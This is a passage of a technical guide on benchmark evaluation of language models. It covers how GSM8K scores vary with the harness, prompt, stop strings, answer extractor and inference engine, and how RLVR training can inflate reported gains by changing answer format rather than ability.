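Wang counts prompt format and answer extraction as further sources of noise, which an evaluator can measure by varying the choice and collecting new predictions. This works well if the settings are a random sample, such as 20 random orders of the same examples. A standard deviation over three hand-picked extractors is harder to interpret because they don't represent any population of extractors. In that case, it is more honest to report the lowest and highest scores with a list of the settings.

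The range should include only settings that a careful evaluator could defend, chosen before anyone sees the scores. A stop string that cuts off solutions is a fault to repair, and so is a cap that truncates most of the outputs. In Verma's extraction experiment, the phrase-or-equals rule doesn't belong in the range because it picked up intermediate arithmetic. Including it would stretch the range down to 54.6% and tell readers more about the rule than the model. The other two rules are both defensible, and a report could give them like this:

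```
Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, marker rule:  87.9% (standard error 0.9, n = 1,319)
Same outputs, two extractors:  87.9% to 90.4%
```

The standard error and the range are better reported on separate lines than combined into one wider error bar, because only the standard error supports a statement about probability. Readers can also act on the range, for example by re-scoring the outputs with the rule they prefer.

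When comparing two models, an evaluator should compute the difference between their scores under each setting, with its paired standard error, and report the range of the differences as well as the range of each model's scores. FlexiDepth, for example, ranged from 5.53 points behind the original Llama-3-8B to 5.31 ahead, depending on the extraction rule. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of each difference is at most 1.4 points, so either result would look convincing on its own. When the extraction rule changes which model scores higher, reading the outputs on which the rules disagree will do more than adding items or seeds to show which model is better.

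## Reproducing a score in another harness

Every harness that runs GSM8K uses the same 1,319 test problems, but each adds its own prompt, stopping rule and extractor. So two harnesses can give the same model different scores even if both work correctly. To reproduce a published score, an evaluator has to match these settings, the code version and sometimes the program that runs the model.

### GSM8K in five harnesses

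The table compares the LM Evaluation Harness with EvalScope, Inspect Evals, Hugging Face's lighteval, and an open-source testing library described in DeepEval's *GSM8K Benchmark*. The lighteval row describes a stored run, and the stop strings for the LM Evaluation Harness come from SkillsMP. Blank cells mark settings to look up in the installed code.

| Harness | Solved examples | Answer format | Stop strings | Cap | Extractor | Metric |
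|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Evaluation Harness, `gsm8k` | 5 | "####", shown in the examples | "Question:" and two end markers | | Strict and flexible | Exact match of strings |
| lighteval | 5 | "####", shown in the examples | "Question:" | 256 | Run on both output and reference | `extractive_match` |
| EvalScope | 4 | `\boxed{}` | | | Numerical value | Accuracy |
| Inspect Evals | 10 | Last line "ANSWER: 18" | | | | Exact match |
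| DeepEval | 3 | | | | | |

Some of these differences are harder to remove than others. DeepEval allows at most three examples, so it can't reproduce a five-example score. Inspect Evals lets the user change the number, but by default it draws the examples at random with a fixed seed, so setting the number to five still doesn't give the same five examples that another harness used. In the lighteval run, the examples differ even between problems in the same test set.

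The answer formats conflict. The Inspect Evals prompt twice instructs the model to use "ANSWER:" and adds that the model need not use `\boxed`, the format EvalScope requests. The strict "####" rule would reject a correct reply to either prompt. Moving stored outputs to another harness therefore works only if the extractor is moved too.

The same metric name can also refer to different comparisons in different harnesses. According to UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*, Inspect's `match()` function has a numeric mode that strips currency symbols, thousands separators and asterisks before comparing numbers. In that mode, unlike in the LM Evaluation Harness, "$18.00" should equal 18. Inspect Evals also calls its criterion an exact match, so an evaluator has to check the task's code to see which comparison it makes.

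The lighteval run's 256-token cap could matter more than any of this, since the same cap cut off most of Qwen3-8B's outputs in Verma's sweep.

GSM8K has more than one configuration in Inspect. A second one, distributed with the dataset, has the model answer each problem four times, prompts for a boxed answer inside a fixed sentence, and uses a language model as the grader.

Copying tutorial code can also produce misleading scores. LM Evaluation Harness' *Your First Task* contains a sample task named `my_gsm8k`, which has no extractor and uses the whole reference solution as the target. A model would have to reproduce that solution word for word to get credit, so it would score near zero if someone used the sample to measure arithmetic.

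Given all this, it is usually easier to install the original harness at the original version than to make another one imitate it.

### The task that matches Meta's figures

The LM Evaluation Harness has a separate task, `gsm8k_cot_llama`, whose prompts follow the settings Meta describes for its Llama 3.1 evaluations. The prompt includes an instruction to end with "The final answer is [answer]", as does zhuqiangLu's configuration. A score from the ordinary `gsm8k` task, whose examples mark the final answer with "####", isn't a replication of Meta's result.

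Choosing the right task isn't enough. Matching Meta's figures also requires two flags:

```
--tasks gsm8k_cot_llama --apply_chat_template --fewshot_as_multiturn
```

As with BBH, the first flag applies the chat template and the second sends the solved examples as separate turns.

According to LM Evaluation Harness' *CLI Reference*, applying the chat template now turns on separate turns automatically unless the user sets that option to false. An old command with only `--apply_chat_template` can therefore produce a different prompt after an upgrade. With the template on, the harness also omits the usual space between a question and its answer, according to LM Evaluation Harness' *Chat Templates*.

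A sample configuration in NVIDIA's *LM Harness Evaluation Type* runs this task with eight examples, both options on and a cap of 256 tokens. The cap may suit Llama's fairly short solutions, but anyone using another model should check it first.

### When the leaderboard and a local run disagree

mobicham, in *GSM8K (5-shot) performance is quite different compared to running lm_eval locally*, got 75.97% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The Open LLM Leaderboard listed 68.69%. The difference is 7.28 points, or 96 problems, and it accounts for 1.21 of the 1.72 points by which the two six-benchmark averages differed. mobicham described the other five scores as more or less similar.

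A maintainer told mobicham to rerun with the leaderboard's commit (the exact saved version of the code) and closed the thread. The advice was sensible, but nobody posted a result. The leaderboard's colon stop string would explain a gap in this direction, but it is only a suspected cause for this model.

The same goes for fzzhang's fine-tuned model, which scored 39.95% on the leaderboard and 76.88% locally. fzzhang wondered whether they had read the wrong metric, since the leaderboard's was labeled "acc" and the local one "exact_match". These are normally the same quantity when one answer is extracted per problem, so the label is unlikely to explain the gap. The maintainer also pointed to the leaderboard's saved outputs, which anyone could have compared with the local ones, but nobody posted a comparison in the thread.

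imone, in *Is the gsm8k evaluated few-shot (no CoT)?*, raised a third case and asked whether the leaderboard's prompt lacked written reasoning. That seems doubtful, because the harness's GSM8K examples are full worked solutions.

| Model and benchmark | Scores | Proposed cause | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 68.69 and 75.97 | Harness version | Suspected |
| fzzhang's 7B model, GSM8K | 39.95 and 76.88 | Harness version | Suspected |
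| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 33.9 and 56.8 | Prompt without reasoning | A user's question, never tested |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 85.8 and 90.9 | Colon as a stop string | Established by changing only that setting |
| LLaMA 65B, MMLU | 48.8 and 63.7 | Different implementation | Established by running both |

The MMLU row comes from 2023, when readers noticed that LLaMA's leaderboard scores were far below those in its paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three implementations on the same models. LLaMA 65B scored 63.6% with the original code, which compared the probabilities of the four answer letters; 63.7% with Stanford's HELM, which checked the letter the model generated; and 48.8% with the LM Evaluation Harness, which compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. It beat Falcon 40B under the first two and lost to it under the third. The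 prompts also differed slightly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the scoring method, but it shows that the implementation caused the gap. The harness's developers then changed their version to match the original.

### What a version number covers

Each task in the LM Evaluation Harness has its own version number, separate from the software's. EleutherAI says task authors should raise it after any breaking change and record the change in the task's README. fzzhang's printout reports task version 2 and a single extractor named "get-answer", while current versions print the strict and flexible scores. A reader can therefore tell from the printout alone that the run predates the current task.

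But the task version covers only the task's configuration. In harness version 0.4.0, a bug in the handling of stop sequences sometimes ended generation too early, and EleutherAI's *Releases* lists the fix under 0.4.1. The bug was in the shared code for running Hugging Face models, so the same GSM8K task version could produce different outputs in 0.4.0 and 0.4.1. The notes for version 0.4.8 by Sutawika and colleagues list a similar bug, which made a match score too low when the harness processed more than one item at a time.

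A task's version number can also change for reasons that don't affect scores. In February 2026 Inspect Evals gave its GSM8K task the version "2-A", and the changelog describes this only as a move to a new numbering scheme. When a version number changes, reading the changelog helps in judging whether scores are likely to differ.

LM Evaluation Harness' *Migration Guide* says that version 0.5, the next major version, will run existing task files through new scoring code. It says the files will keep working, but that doesn't guarantee identical scores. Scoring the same stored outputs under both versions would show whether the scores change. Version 0.5 also lets users choose a prompt format by adding a suffix to the task name, such as `my_task@generate`, so a report has to include the suffix when it names the task.

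### The inference engine

Even an identical harness and prompt can give different scores under different inference engines. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same models under five engines and under Hugging Face's transformers library, which served as the reference. They fixed the weights, the 16-bit precision, the hardware and the prompts, processed one item at a time, and always took the most probable token. These are some of their GSM8K scores, in per cent:

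| Engine | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.47 | 84.23 | 90.83 |
| vLLM | 78.32 | 83.85 | 90.47 |
| SGLang | 78.24 | 84.23 | 90.45 |
| llama.cpp | 78.24 | 84.15 | 90.45 |
| LMDeploy | 73.54 | 84.53 | 90.45 |
| Ollama | 61.87 | 74.30 | 90.75 |

The study's headline figure is a 16.60-point spread in the DeepSeek model's scores across the five engines and the reference. Without the reference, the spread is 16.45 points. Most scores in the table differ much less. Three engines' scores for the DeepSeek model are within a quarter of a point of the reference, and all six scores for Qwen3 4B are within 0.38 points of each other.

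#### Defaults that can be corrected

Pape and colleagues traced the large gaps mainly to two defaults. Ollama adds a beginning-of-text marker to the prompt, even when the user has already applied the chat template and asked for raw input. LMDeploy does the same for the DeepSeek model. The template presumably already includes that marker, so it appears twice. Qwen3 4B is unaffected because its template doesn't use one.

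Ollama also applies a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. This is a poor setting for arithmetic, where a solution has to keep repeating the numbers in the problem. The study removed each default separately:

| Engine and model | Default removed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, DeepSeek 7B | Extra beginning marker | 61.87 | 69.22 |
| Ollama, DeepSeek 7B | Repetition penalty | 61.87 | 73.54 |
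| LMDeploy, DeepSeek 7B | Extra beginning marker | 73.54 | 78.24 |
| Ollama, Llama 3.1 8B | Extra beginning marker | 74.30 | 82.64 |
| Ollama, Llama 3.1 8B | Repetition penalty | 74.30 | 75.97 |

For LMDeploy, removing one token closes nearly the whole gap to the reference. The two gains for the DeepSeek model on Ollama add up to 19.0 points, more than the 16.6-point gap, so their effects must overlap or other differences must offset part of them. The differences corrected here are in the prompt and the decoding settings, so an evaluator can find and fix them without knowing how an engine does its arithmetic.

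#### Numerical drift

The remaining differences come from rounding. A computer rounds after each operation on decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Engines reorder these operations to save time, commonly through prefix caching, which reuses the computation for text that several prompts share. If two candidate tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the output may then differ.

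On GSM8K, switching off individual optimisations or changing how an engine breaks ties moved the three models' scores by between −1.06 and +0.46 points. The largest change on GPQA was 3.54 points, which is only seven answers out of 198. None of these changes consistently raised or lowered scores.

A total score can change only slightly even when many individual answers change. Verma found that switching the attention backend, the code for one central step of the model's computation, changed the generated text on 39% to 55% of prompts within one engine. Most changes in wording don't change the answer, so this mainly affects people who need identical text.

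*Attention to Detail* (2026) reports that the attention backend and prefix caching in vLLM can shift accuracy by as much as the difference between models of different sizes. The study measured accuracy on only two datasets, neither of them GSM8K, so the small effects in Pape and colleagues' GSM8K experiments may not carry over to other tasks.

Engine choice rarely changed the ranking of models in Pape and colleagues' data. Of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, 19 kept the reference order. The exception was LMDeploy on GPQA, where DeepSeek moved ahead of Qwen3 4B by one question. When models clearly differ in ability, the engine is probably less of a concern than the extractor. For a claimed gain of half a point, it makes sense to run both models on the same engine.

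### The order of checks

Before searching for the cause of a mismatch, it helps to run the original harness version with the original command. If that gives the published score, the cause is a difference between two known configurations, and the evaluator can find it by changing one setting at a time. If it doesn't, something outside the recorded configuration differs, such as the model's revision, the inference engine or an unreported option.

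The checks then follow the text from the prompt to the score:

1. *Version.* Compare the harness commit, the full task name and the task version, and read the changelog between them.
2. *Prompt.* Print several complete prompts with `--write_out` and compare the instructions, the examples and their order. LM Evaluation Harness warns that `--num_fewshot 0` and leaving the option out can behave differently, because a task may set its own default.
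3. *Template.* Compare the prompts as token numbers as well as text. This exposes a doubled beginning marker, which the printed prompt may not show.
4. *Stops.* Compare the stop strings and count how many outputs ended at each.
5. *Cap.* Compare the truncation rates as well as the caps themselves.
6. *Extractor.* Run both extractors on both sets of outputs.
7. *Metric.* Compare the normalisation, whether the code compares strings or numbers, and how it averages the results.
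8. *Engine.* Compare the version and every decoding setting, including the repetition penalty, then rerun some of the problems in transformers.

The version check comes first because a single version difference can explain all the other differences. The engine check comes last because it requires new runs, and because checking the prompt and decoding settings would already catch the largest engine effects that Pape and colleagues found.

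The extractor check can show whether the difference comes from scoring or generation. Suppose a model scores 76% in harness A and 69% in harness B. If A's extractor gives about 76% on both sets of outputs and B's gives about 69% on both, the cause is in the scoring. If each set of outputs keeps its score under either extractor, the cause is in generation, and checks 6 and 7 are unnecessary. A mixed result means the prompt and extractor have to match, as with "ANSWER:" and "####".

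Short runs are useful for finding a fault but are weak confirmation of a score. In a run on 50 problems, zhuqiangLu reproduced DeepSeek's figure of about 82%. The standard error of that result is 5.5 points, so the score is clearly higher than the 64% from the first attempt, but the run couldn't distinguish 82% from 75%. The LM Evaluation Harness documentation likewise says not to report results from a run with `--limit` as benchmark scores.

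### One wrong answer traced through the log

The lighteval run includes the typing-speed record mentioned near the start, which scored 0 because the extracted answer was 34 instead of 52. The full record has enough information to determine whether the error came from the model or the extractor.

In the problem, Jared types 47 words a minute, improves to 52 after some lessons, and then gains another 5. The correct answer is the average of 47, 52 and 57.

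The input has five worked examples before the question, all ending in "####", and no chat template. The record's field for the number of examples is set to 0, so the input text is more reliable than that field. The question is complete.

The stop string is "Question:", and the stored text ends after the answer line. The list of output tokens still contains the part that the harness removed. Its last two tokens are the same two that open every problem in the prompt, so the model had begun another "Question:" and generation stopped in the right place. The output is 130 tokens long, so the 256-token cap did not cut it off.

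The model's last line is "#### 34". Strict and flexible extraction would both return 34, the value in the log. This value differs from 52 as a string and as a number.

The remaining possible cause is the model's reasoning. The model added 47 and 52 to get 99, added 5 to get 104, and divided by 3, treating the increase of 5 as the third measurement. It then wrote 34 instead of the 34.67 it had calculated, but the answer would have been wrong even with correct rounding, so the score of 0 is correct.

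Another model scored 0 on the same problem because of the colon stop string, so the only way to tell a model's mistake from a harness's is to read the output.

To audit a whole run, an evaluator can save every input and output with `--log_samples`, match the two logs by problem, and read the problems that only one run got right. mobicham's local run must have had at least 96 of these, so reading 20 or 30 would very likely have revealed the main cause. After each change, the evaluator can rerun chosen problems by number with the harness's `--samples` option. This takes much less compute than repeating the benchmark, though the final score still needs a full run.

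### What a report has to disclose

Verma notes that researchers have settled conventions for describing datasets, prompts, decoding settings and seeds, but none for the inference engine, the software that runs the model. Pape and colleagues found 9,018 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025 that ran open models locally. Of the 2,257 with no link to code, only 36% named the engine. Even among the 6,098 linked GitHub repositories, only about 63% specified the software environment.

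The fields below combine recommendations from Verma and from Pape and colleagues with the settings that caused the disagreements above:

| Part of the run | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact checkpoint and revision, numerical precision, any compression |
| Task | Harness version or commit, full task name, task version, number of problems |
| Prompt | One complete prompt, the choice and order of examples, chat template, whether examples are separate turns |
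| Generation | Stop strings, cap, truncation rate, output lengths, temperature, repetition penalty, thinking mode |
| Scoring | Extraction rule, normalisation, treatment of missing or multiple answers, metric, averaging |
| Engine | Name and version, hardware, batch size, attention backend, prefix caching |
| Results | Score, standard error, answers per problem, score for each problem |

The command, task file, exact software versions and logged samples from the run cover nearly every row, and they are less likely to contain mistakes than a paragraph written from memory. *Attention to Detail* also recommends publishing the complete engine configuration. A list of only the options the evaluator changed would miss both of Ollama's harmful settings, because they were defaults.

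Reports on models served through a company's interface need different fields, because the user can't see the engine or prevent changes to it. Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the provider, the exact model name, the date, all request settings and any identifier the service returns for its current system. If the service passes requests on to several providers, the report should also name the provider that handled each request, where the service discloses it, and say whether the service retried failed requests elsewhere. If the user can keep neither the provider nor the model revision constant, the score describes the service on the date of the run, and an outsider may be unable to find the cause of a later mismatch.

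## When a score gain is only a change of format

A comparison between two models can be unfair even when both are run with the same harness, version and settings, because the models may write their answers in different places. This matters most when one model is a further-trained copy of the other. The extra training can change where the model puts its answer, and the harness then reports that change as higher accuracy.

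Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes score gains that are only a change of format likely. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program extracts and checks each final answer, and training makes the solutions with correct answers more probable. If the program reads only `\boxed{}`, a correct answer in a plain sentence gets no reward. The model therefore learns to use the box along with any mathematics it learns, and it may keep using the box on other kinds of question.

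Lyu gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. On a question about a runner's average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B writes "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A copy trained with RLVR, from the public SimpleRL-Zoo release, ends with `\boxed{B}`. Both are right, but an extractor that accepts only boxed answers marks only the trained model correct. Over 500 questions, the measured gain from training is 30.6 points with that extractor and 9.8 points when the same outputs are scored with one that accepts either form.

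### Splitting a gain in two

Let h be the harness's extractor and f a fixed extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer in any of several forms. Both read the same outputs from the base model and the trained model:

reported gain = accuracy(trained, h) − accuracy(base, h)

fixed-extractor gain = accuracy(trained, f) − accuracy(base, f)

format gain = reported gain − fixed-extractor gain

format share = format gain / reported gain

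In the ARC-Challenge example, the format gain is 20.8 points and the format share is 68%. To combine many comparisons, Lyu divides the sum of the format gains by the sum of the reported gains. Averaging the shares instead would let a comparison with a reported gain near zero dominate the result.

The format gain is the part of the score gain that f does not confirm, so the split is only as accurate as f. For multiple choice, Lyu's fixed extractor looks first for a letter in a box, then for phrases such as "the answer is" and "Answer:", then for a line that contains only a letter, and finally for a letter after "option" or "choice". If it finds none of these, the item counts as wrong. Leaving such items out would let a model raise its accuracy by giving no clear answer to hard questions.

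A fixed extractor that is too permissive can also distort the estimate of how much of a gain comes from format. An extractor from an early pilot accepted any token after an equals sign. It extracted an answer from 80.4% of one base model's outputs and 99.8% of the trained model's, which lowered the share of the MMLU gain attributed to format from 88% to 55%.

### Seven pairs of base and trained models

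Lyu applied this method to seven pairs of models from three public releases. The models in each pair differed only in RLVR training. The extractors came from six public code repositories, and four of them could parse multiple-choice answers. Every model answered under two prompts, one that requested a single letter inside `\boxed{}` and one that requested no format.

The main result covers MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, because researchers often take a gain on these benchmarks as a sign that training on mathematics has helped with other subjects. Each comparison used one pair of models, one benchmark, one prompt and one extractor. It counted only if the reported gain was clearly positive, the fixed extractor found an answer in at least 50% of each model's outputs, and those two rates differed by no more than 20 percentage points. Forty-six comparisons, from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter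 models, met these criteria.

The average gain was 22.5 points with the harness extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor. The pooled format share was 82%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 87%. The share falls to 75% when the analysis includes every comparison with a nonzero reported gain but keeps the rule about readable outputs.

The difference comes from how the models format their answers. Where the fixed extractor could read a multiple-choice answer on these benchmarks, 26.6% of the base models' outputs contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the trained models'. Nearly all the other base-model answers followed a phrase such as "the answer is".

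Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so it needed an independent check. Two language models read 2,720 of the responses without access to the correct answers or the identity of the model that wrote each one, and a third settled disagreements. Where the fixed extractor had found a letter, their readings matched it 98.6% of the time. They also found answers in about a tenth of the responses where it had found none, and these answers were more often correct for the trained models. The format share was 77% when scored from these readings. The sample is too small to show whether 77% and 82% differ, and no person has checked the readings.

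The reported gain also varies greatly with the extractor. All five gains below come from the ARC-Challenge outputs in the opening example:

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | Last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | Box or stated answer | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
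| simple-evals | A line "Answer: X" | −1.8 |

The real gain is probably even smaller than 9.8 points. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's outputs, compared with 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, Qwen2.5-Math's extractor found the correct letter, usually because the model had written out the whole option on its own line. On a sample of 80 of these questions, the independent readers scored both models at 90%, so nearly all of the 30.6-point gain may come from the change of format.

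Across the 46 comparisons, the format share was 85% and 83% for the two extractors that read only boxes, and 56% for Qwen2.5-Math's.

### Why 82% isn't a general figure

Lyu also tested Qwen2.5-32B and a copy trained with a different RLVR recipe, DAPO. The format share was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Before generating the outputs, Lyu had declared that a share below 40% on this pair would limit the main result to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. The pair differs from the others in both training recipe and size, so this test can't separate their effects. Training changed where the answer appeared much less than in the smaller models, which may explain the low share. The 32B base model already used a box in 99.2% of its outputs when the prompt requested one, and the trained model used one in only 14.8% when the prompt didn't.

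The prompt can affect the format share of a gain as much as the model does. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU, the share was 31% in a pilot with a different system message, compared with 88% and 86% for the same base and trained models under the two main prompts. In the pilot, the base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its outputs, and the trained model in 24%. When they did give one, the two models were right about equally often (55.8% and 56.7%). Most of the remaining gain therefore came from the trained model giving an answer more often. The format gain excludes this improvement because the fixed extractor counts a missing answer as wrong, so a low format share doesn't prove that the trained model reasons better.

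An extractor can also hide part of an improvement. On mathematics problems, the average gain over four comparisons was 9.1 points with the LM Evaluation Harness's flexible rule and 11.9 with the fixed extractor. But a fixed extractor can also fail badly. In a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions, training moved answers out of the places that the fixed extractor checks, so the score under that extractor fell by 19 points. The score didn't change under one of the box extractors and rose by 5 points under the other.

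The largest limitation is that Lyu didn't recompute any published gain. Both the outputs and the use of box-first extractors on these three benchmarks were new, though those extractors accounted for 97.6% of the reported gain. SimpleRL-Zoo's paper reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 18.6 points on MMLU. With the prompt that requests a box, Lyu's outputs show a gain of 31.8 points under a box-only extractor, a gain of 3.8 under the fixed extractor and a loss of 12.2 under Qwen2.5-Math's extractor. None of these matches the published gain, so they don't show how much of the 18.6 points is due to format.

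Published results could still include gains that come only from a change of format. Lyu looked at 18 recent releases of reasoning models and found 17 sets of multiple-choice results from outside the training domain. At least 13 of those sets were scored by extracting answers from generated text.

### Rewarding the marker

In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained their own models on GSM8K, which let them change the reward and observe the effect. They scored each output under two rules. The strict rule took the first answer after "####". The lenient rule did the same but used the last number if there was no marked answer, as in Da and colleagues' composite.

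| Model and prompt | Strict score before training | Strict score after | Strict gain | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, default prompt | 11.1% | 75.4% | 64.3 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one solved example | 55.5% | 72.3% | 16.8 | 3.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, default prompt | 10.2% | 41.5% | 31.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, default prompt | 77.7% | 91.6% | 13.9 | −0.2 |

With the lenient rule as the fixed extractor, the format share in the first row is 93%. In the second row, which is perhaps more useful in practice, adding a single solved example to the prompt raised the untrained model's strict score by 44 points, so a better prompt could have produced most of the apparent gain from training.

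The reward's requirement for a marker caused most of the strict gain. When Chang and colleagues removed that requirement and rewarded only correct answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B's average strict gain over three training runs fell from 62.7 to 7.3 points.

Another experiment used ordinary fine-tuning on 7,377 solutions that differed only in the final marker. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 55.9 points lower when the prompt and extractor used "####" than when they used the box. After fine-tuning on the "####" version, it scored 53.5 points higher. Its lenient accuracy fell from 70% to about 55% during this training, so a model can learn an answer format while its answers get worse.

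People also judged 625 responses from three of the settings, without seeing which model had written them. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the strict gain exceeded the gain in correct answers by at least 34 points, after allowing for sampling error. The gain in correct answers itself could be anywhere between −27 and +30 points. The judgements are strong evidence that the strict score exaggerated the improvement, but they leave it largely unclear whether the model gave more correct answers.

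### Understated baselines

A gain also looks too large if the base model's starting score is understated. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning with official figures and standardised evaluations of the same models. Most of the papers had understated the starting score substantially. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the base model does in a proper evaluation. The essay suggests possible causes, including unsuitable answer formats, poor parsing, low token caps and a lack of solved examples.

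*Spurious Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and tested it on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 28.8 points, rewarding only the answer format raised it by 16.4, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. The paper's starting score was about 49%, but *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* measured 64.3% for the same untrained model in a standardised evaluation. The format reward therefore raised the score to about 65%, roughly what the untrained model scored in that evaluation. Rewarding correct answers raised it to about 78%, a gain that the low baseline can't fully explain.

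A weakness of this comparison is that the two starting scores come from different set-ups. A better set-up might also raise the trained model's score, in which case the gain would shrink by less than the rise in the baseline. Running both models through the same set-up would show how much the gain shrinks, which is why Chandak and colleagues want authors to publish their trained models and the output for every item.

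*A Sober Look* did this for models that were already public, using an extractor that can recognise equivalent expressions. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on competition problems, but the re-evaluation found no significant improvement. It did find that SimpleRL-Zoo's training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 76.9% on MATH-500. That training probably improved the model's mathematics, even though Lyu found that the same release's gains on multiple choice came mostly from a change of format.

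### Format gains without training

The same problem arises when the model stays fixed and only the method of using it changes. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, studied self-revision, in which a model reviews its own answer and may change it. They split the change in accuracy into three parts:

total change = content change + answers recovered − answers lost

The content change covers items where the extractor could parse both the original and the revised answer. A recovered answer is a correct revision of an answer the extractor couldn't parse. A lost answer was correct and parseable before revision but couldn't be parsed afterward.

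Qwen3.5-9B gained 14.5 points on MMLU from revising its answers, but changes in content accounted for only 0.8 points. The extractor had failed on 19.8% of the original answers, and most of the gain came from giving the model a second chance to write its answer in a form the extractor could read.

An unreadable original answer might have been wrong too, in which case the revision did improve it. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the stored reasoning and forced the model to follow it with one valid option letter, before and after revision. This reduced the gain from 14.5 to 5.3 points. In the six combinations of model and task where at least 8% of the original answers were unreadable, forcing an answer closed 55% to 85% of the gap between the total change and the content change. The rest of the gap is hard to interpret because the extra step may give the model another chance to solve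 the problem, as with Jo and colleagues' restated answers.

Format effects can reverse a conclusion. Revision appeared to lower Qwen3.5-2B's MMLU score by 5.3 points with prompts that often led the model to run out of tokens, but to raise it by 8.0 points with repaired prompts. The part of the change that came from content was small, at +0.4 and −2.3 points respectively. On TriviaQA, revision did bring a small real improvement.

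Shorter answers can look better for a similar reason. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) instructed models to answer in a telegraphic style, without words such as articles and prepositions. On MMLU's science and mathematics subjects, Gemma-4-E4B scored 35.3 points higher in this style than in full sentences. Its extraction rate also rose, from 49% to 88%.

A simple identity shows how much this could matter:

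accuracy = extraction rate × accuracy of the extracted answers

If 90% of the extracted answers were right in both styles, accuracy would rise from 44% to 79% with no change in answer quality, which would account for almost the whole gain. The full-sentence answers were capped at 400 tokens, so truncation probably caused many of the failures. If so, a new run with a higher cap would be needed.

Adeyemi and colleagues didn't count this as an improvement in reasoning. They report an advantage for the short style over full sentences only where the extraction rate for full sentences is at least 95%. This is a sensible filter for large gains, but the up to 5% of answers that were not extracted could still produce an apparent gain of up to five points.

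### Is following the format part of the ability?

One might object that a format gain is a real gain. If the prompt tells the model to put its answer after "####", a model that ignores this has failed part of the task. A program that reads the answer from that marker will get nothing, however good the reasoning was. On this view, a model that improves from 11% to 75% under strict extraction has become far more useful, and a lenient extractor would hide that improvement.

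Chandak and colleagues disagree. The papers they criticise claim better reasoning, but a model that has mainly learned to work with the evaluation format hasn't become better at reasoning. If a solved example or a better parser gives the same improvement, little of it should be credited to training.

Much of the disagreement depends on what the prompt requested. A base model that writes "The correct answer is B" has not broken an instruction if the prompt didn't ask for a boxed answer, so neither argument justifies marking it wrong. In Lyu's data, the format share was 86% under the prompt with no format request of its own and 79% under the prompt that requested a boxed answer. Someone who values compliance can fairly count the format gain under the second prompt as an improvement, but it isn't evidence that mathematical training improved the model's knowledge of other subjects.

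Training may also teach a model one format rather than how to follow format instructions. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to use the box and then requested "####" instead. Before training, 95.45% of its responses had a number after that marker. After training, the share fell by 35 to 74 points in four of five runs and rose by 2.5 points in the fifth. In those four runs, almost every response without the marker had a box. When the prompt requested a box, the trained models used one at least 99.55% of the time.

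A strict score in the trained format can therefore rise while the model gets worse at following other formats. This seriously weakens the argument from compliance, since a user's program may need a format that training never rewarded. However, OLMo-2, which already followed requests for JSON and XML more than 97% of the time, showed almost no such tradeoff after training on one of the two.

A model can write the answer marker and still put the wrong answer after it. When Chang and colleagues used MATH-500 to test a model trained to use the marker "####", 67 of 500 responses had the correct value in a box and a wrong value after the marker. In one, the model derived −50 and then wrote "#### 50". Someone grading the reasoning might give credit for this, but a program that reads the answer after the marker would get the wrong number.

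The choice of extractor should follow from the claim that the score has to support:

| Claim | Prompt | Extractor |
|---|---|---|
| The output will work in another program | Requests the program's format from every model | Strict extraction at the required marker |
| One model solves more problems | The same for every model, with a solved example if the base model needs one | One fixed extractor that reads every format the models use |
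| The model follows format requests | Several formats, including some that training didn't reward | A check for the requested format, whether or not the answer is right |

A paper that claims both better reasoning and easier use in other programs needs both the fixed-extractor score and the strict one.

Lyu recommends naming the extractor behind every score, reporting its extraction rate on the base model, and re-scoring the outputs with a second extractor. A low extraction rate means the first large gain may be format, and an evaluator who checks the rate before training starts can still change the prompt or the extractor. Re-scoring takes little computing power. Generating the outputs for the seven pairs took about 30 hours of GPU time, but all the later scoring could run on a laptop. The second extractor needs its own check against hand labels, and the difference between the two gains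 needs a paired standard error.
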